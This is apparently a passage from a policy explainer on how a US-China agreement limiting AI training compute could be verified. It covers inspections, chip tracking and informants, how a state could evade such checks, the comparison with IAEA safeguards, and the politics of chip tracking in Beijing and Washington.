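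The chance of catching a violation depends much more on the share of records that are false than on the total. If 1 per cent are false, 60 checks would find a false record only 45 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 to get back to 95 per cent. In a country that declares a million chips, a secret run on 32,000 of them would make about 3 per cent of that period's records false, if each record covers the same amount of computing. Sixty checks would then have about an 86 per cent chance of catching it.

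These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that running the work again always exposes a false record. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different equipment, and a careful cheat would make false records look plausible. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the 95 per cent chance of detection in the first example falls to 78 per cent. That is still far above the one third that would deter cheating in the simple game described earlier, but it applies only to chips that inspectors know about.

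The bigger difficulty is where to do the checking. No American company would send its code and training data to a Chinese laboratory, or the other way round. The two countries would need a data centre that both trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, addresses a smaller part of the problem, which is how to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust. It does not cover undeclared chips.

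Harack argued in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published the same month, found that meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and similar mechanisms "do not yet exist at governance grade". This finding is compatible with Harack's argument, which is about what engineers could build.

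### Inspectors, trackers and informants

On-site inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. They could also cut most of the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could no longer exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart like this idea because inspectors would not have to see any code. However, inspectors would still learn a good deal about how a rival builds its data centres.

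On-chip mechanisms could replace some of these visits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how to verify a chip's rough location. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply shows little about the chip's location, because network delays may have caused it. If somebody extracts the chip's secret key, another device could reply in its place.

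Chips that report on their own work would reveal much more, but they require the most trust. Each country would have to believe that the other's chips report nothing else. Baker and colleagues suggest instead a separate device that both countries have examined and that reads the data passing between chips. Companies could add some versions of this device to the chips they already have.

Staff could reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. A secret training run needs engineers, any of whom could report it, and inspectors could interview staff at declared sites and compare their answers. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud, which paid three informants $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. But American law protected those informants, whereas an engineer in either country who told a foreign government about a secret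 AI project might go to prison for espionage. An agreement would have to make such reports legal, and staff would have to trust that they wouldn't be punished.

### What would defeat the checks?

More efficient algorithms are the most predictable threat. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a fifth of the computation, the run in the example needs only about 6,400 chips and 9 megawatts. That puts it below both the legal limit and the size that satellites can reliably detect. The governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch far more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

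A side that wanted to cheat without waiting for better algorithms could split the original run among five undeclared sites of 6,400 chips each. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but it is improving, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If the side could accept a slower run, it could instead use a single site of 7,000 chips, which would finish in about 14 months without exceeding 10 megawatts.

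Much of a model's ability now comes from computing done after the main training run, when developers let the model practise on problems and learn from its own attempts, or give it more time to work on each answer. A limit on the main run would not cover either of these. Much of this computing also resembles ordinary service to customers, so it would be hard to tell the two apart with power meters. Cutting the connections between groups of chips would not stop it either, because that method is designed to let the chips keep answering questions.

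Limits on training are even harder to verify for open-weight models, because anyone who copies one starts with the expensive part of the training already done. Scher and others have drafted a treaty that would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. At the speed assumed above, 100 chips would reach that limit in 29 days, and they would fit into the container mentioned earlier, which inspectors would have little chance of finding. The governments would therefore have to agree on which model weights companies may publish.

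Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up with the frozen frontier. In his main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months if it cheated after two years. The agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. This rises to almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never have a reason to sign.

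Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend on payoffs he assumed. He also counts only the money spent on monitoring, though governments may care more about the secrets inspectors could learn. The direction of the result is more believable than the dates. It suggests that a long pause would also need limits on new chips, or monitoring that gets better every year.

### How does this compare with nuclear inspections?

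The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear material and sites. Inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. The agency also checks these declarations against satellite images. Much of this could work for AI, with chips in place of uranium. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through how each of the agency's tools might apply to AI.

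Inspectors can also miss undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency's inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. After the programme was discovered in 1991, governments agreed on new rules that give inspectors wider access in countries that accept them.

Nuclear material is easier to police than computing. It leaves traces that inspectors can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth, whereas a chip used in a forbidden training run looks like any other. The computing needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't. And the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and admit the agency only to civilian sites that they offer voluntarily. Under an AI agreement, both would have to accept checks on a technology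 they consider vital to their security, which the IAEA has never asked of them.

Washington accepted such checks with Moscow. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements possible and helped bring about the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Research on verification can therefore come before the political will to use it. But China has never had a comparable treaty with the United States, so officials from the two countries would have no shared routine to build on.

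### Why is a ban on military uses harder to verify?

The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting has no known provision for checking compliance. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Satellites would be of little use for checking an agreement on weapons that act alone. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but software that picks targets can run on a few chips in a vehicle or a command post. Outsiders can't see whether the software or an officer makes the decision, and engineers could change which one does with an update after inspectors leave. To prove that none of its weapons acts alone, an army would have to open its software and communications to a likely enemy, who would look for weaknesses. This would make the army less secure, which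 is why Harack and colleagues expect only limited progress on weapons even after five years.

Nuclear command is the extreme case. A government could show an inspector the room where an officer has to confirm a launch, but the inspector would not learn whether the officer ever questions the computer's recommendations.

Promises like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons can still be worth making without verification, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and each would probably keep its word anyway. Battlefield weapons are different because drones that can attack without human approval may give an army an advantage in a fight, so each side has a reason to cheat and the other has no good way to find out.

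### What have Beijing and Washington said about inspection and tracking?

Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the Chinese public, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Neither China nor the United States requires the independent monitors inside laboratories that some American companies favour. Even if both did, each government would be relying on monitors the other had approved.

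China accepts foreign inspectors in some fields, for example at chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, but its regulators reacted with suspicion to American plans for tracking chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The administration noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and switching them off remotely as mature (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

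Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities had told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Their concern is understandable, because a foreign power could use tracking to target the chips and a remote switch to disable them in a crisis. The concern also suited Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The episode is good evidence that China rejects tracking under American control, but much weaker evidence that it would reject a system both countries designed and inspected together, which Washington wasn't offering.

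American politicians favour tracking chips, but as a way to keep them out of China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on the government to explore location checks for this purpose. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected smuggling. It was still a bill on 2 December 2026, when some lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

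The industry's position has shifted. In March 2026, the US semiconductor association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit where their chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

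The bill would let Washington locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to confirm its licence before going online. If Congress passed it, the Cyberspace Administration's fear of remote shutdown would look well founded, and Beijing would probably become more suspicious of any American hardware in a verification system.

Vice President Vance has said he doesn't know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Verification could resolve that doubt, but only if each country could check the other. China would want to know as much about the chips in Virginia and Texas as the United States knows about those in Malaysia, but Nvidia's tool reports only to American officials.
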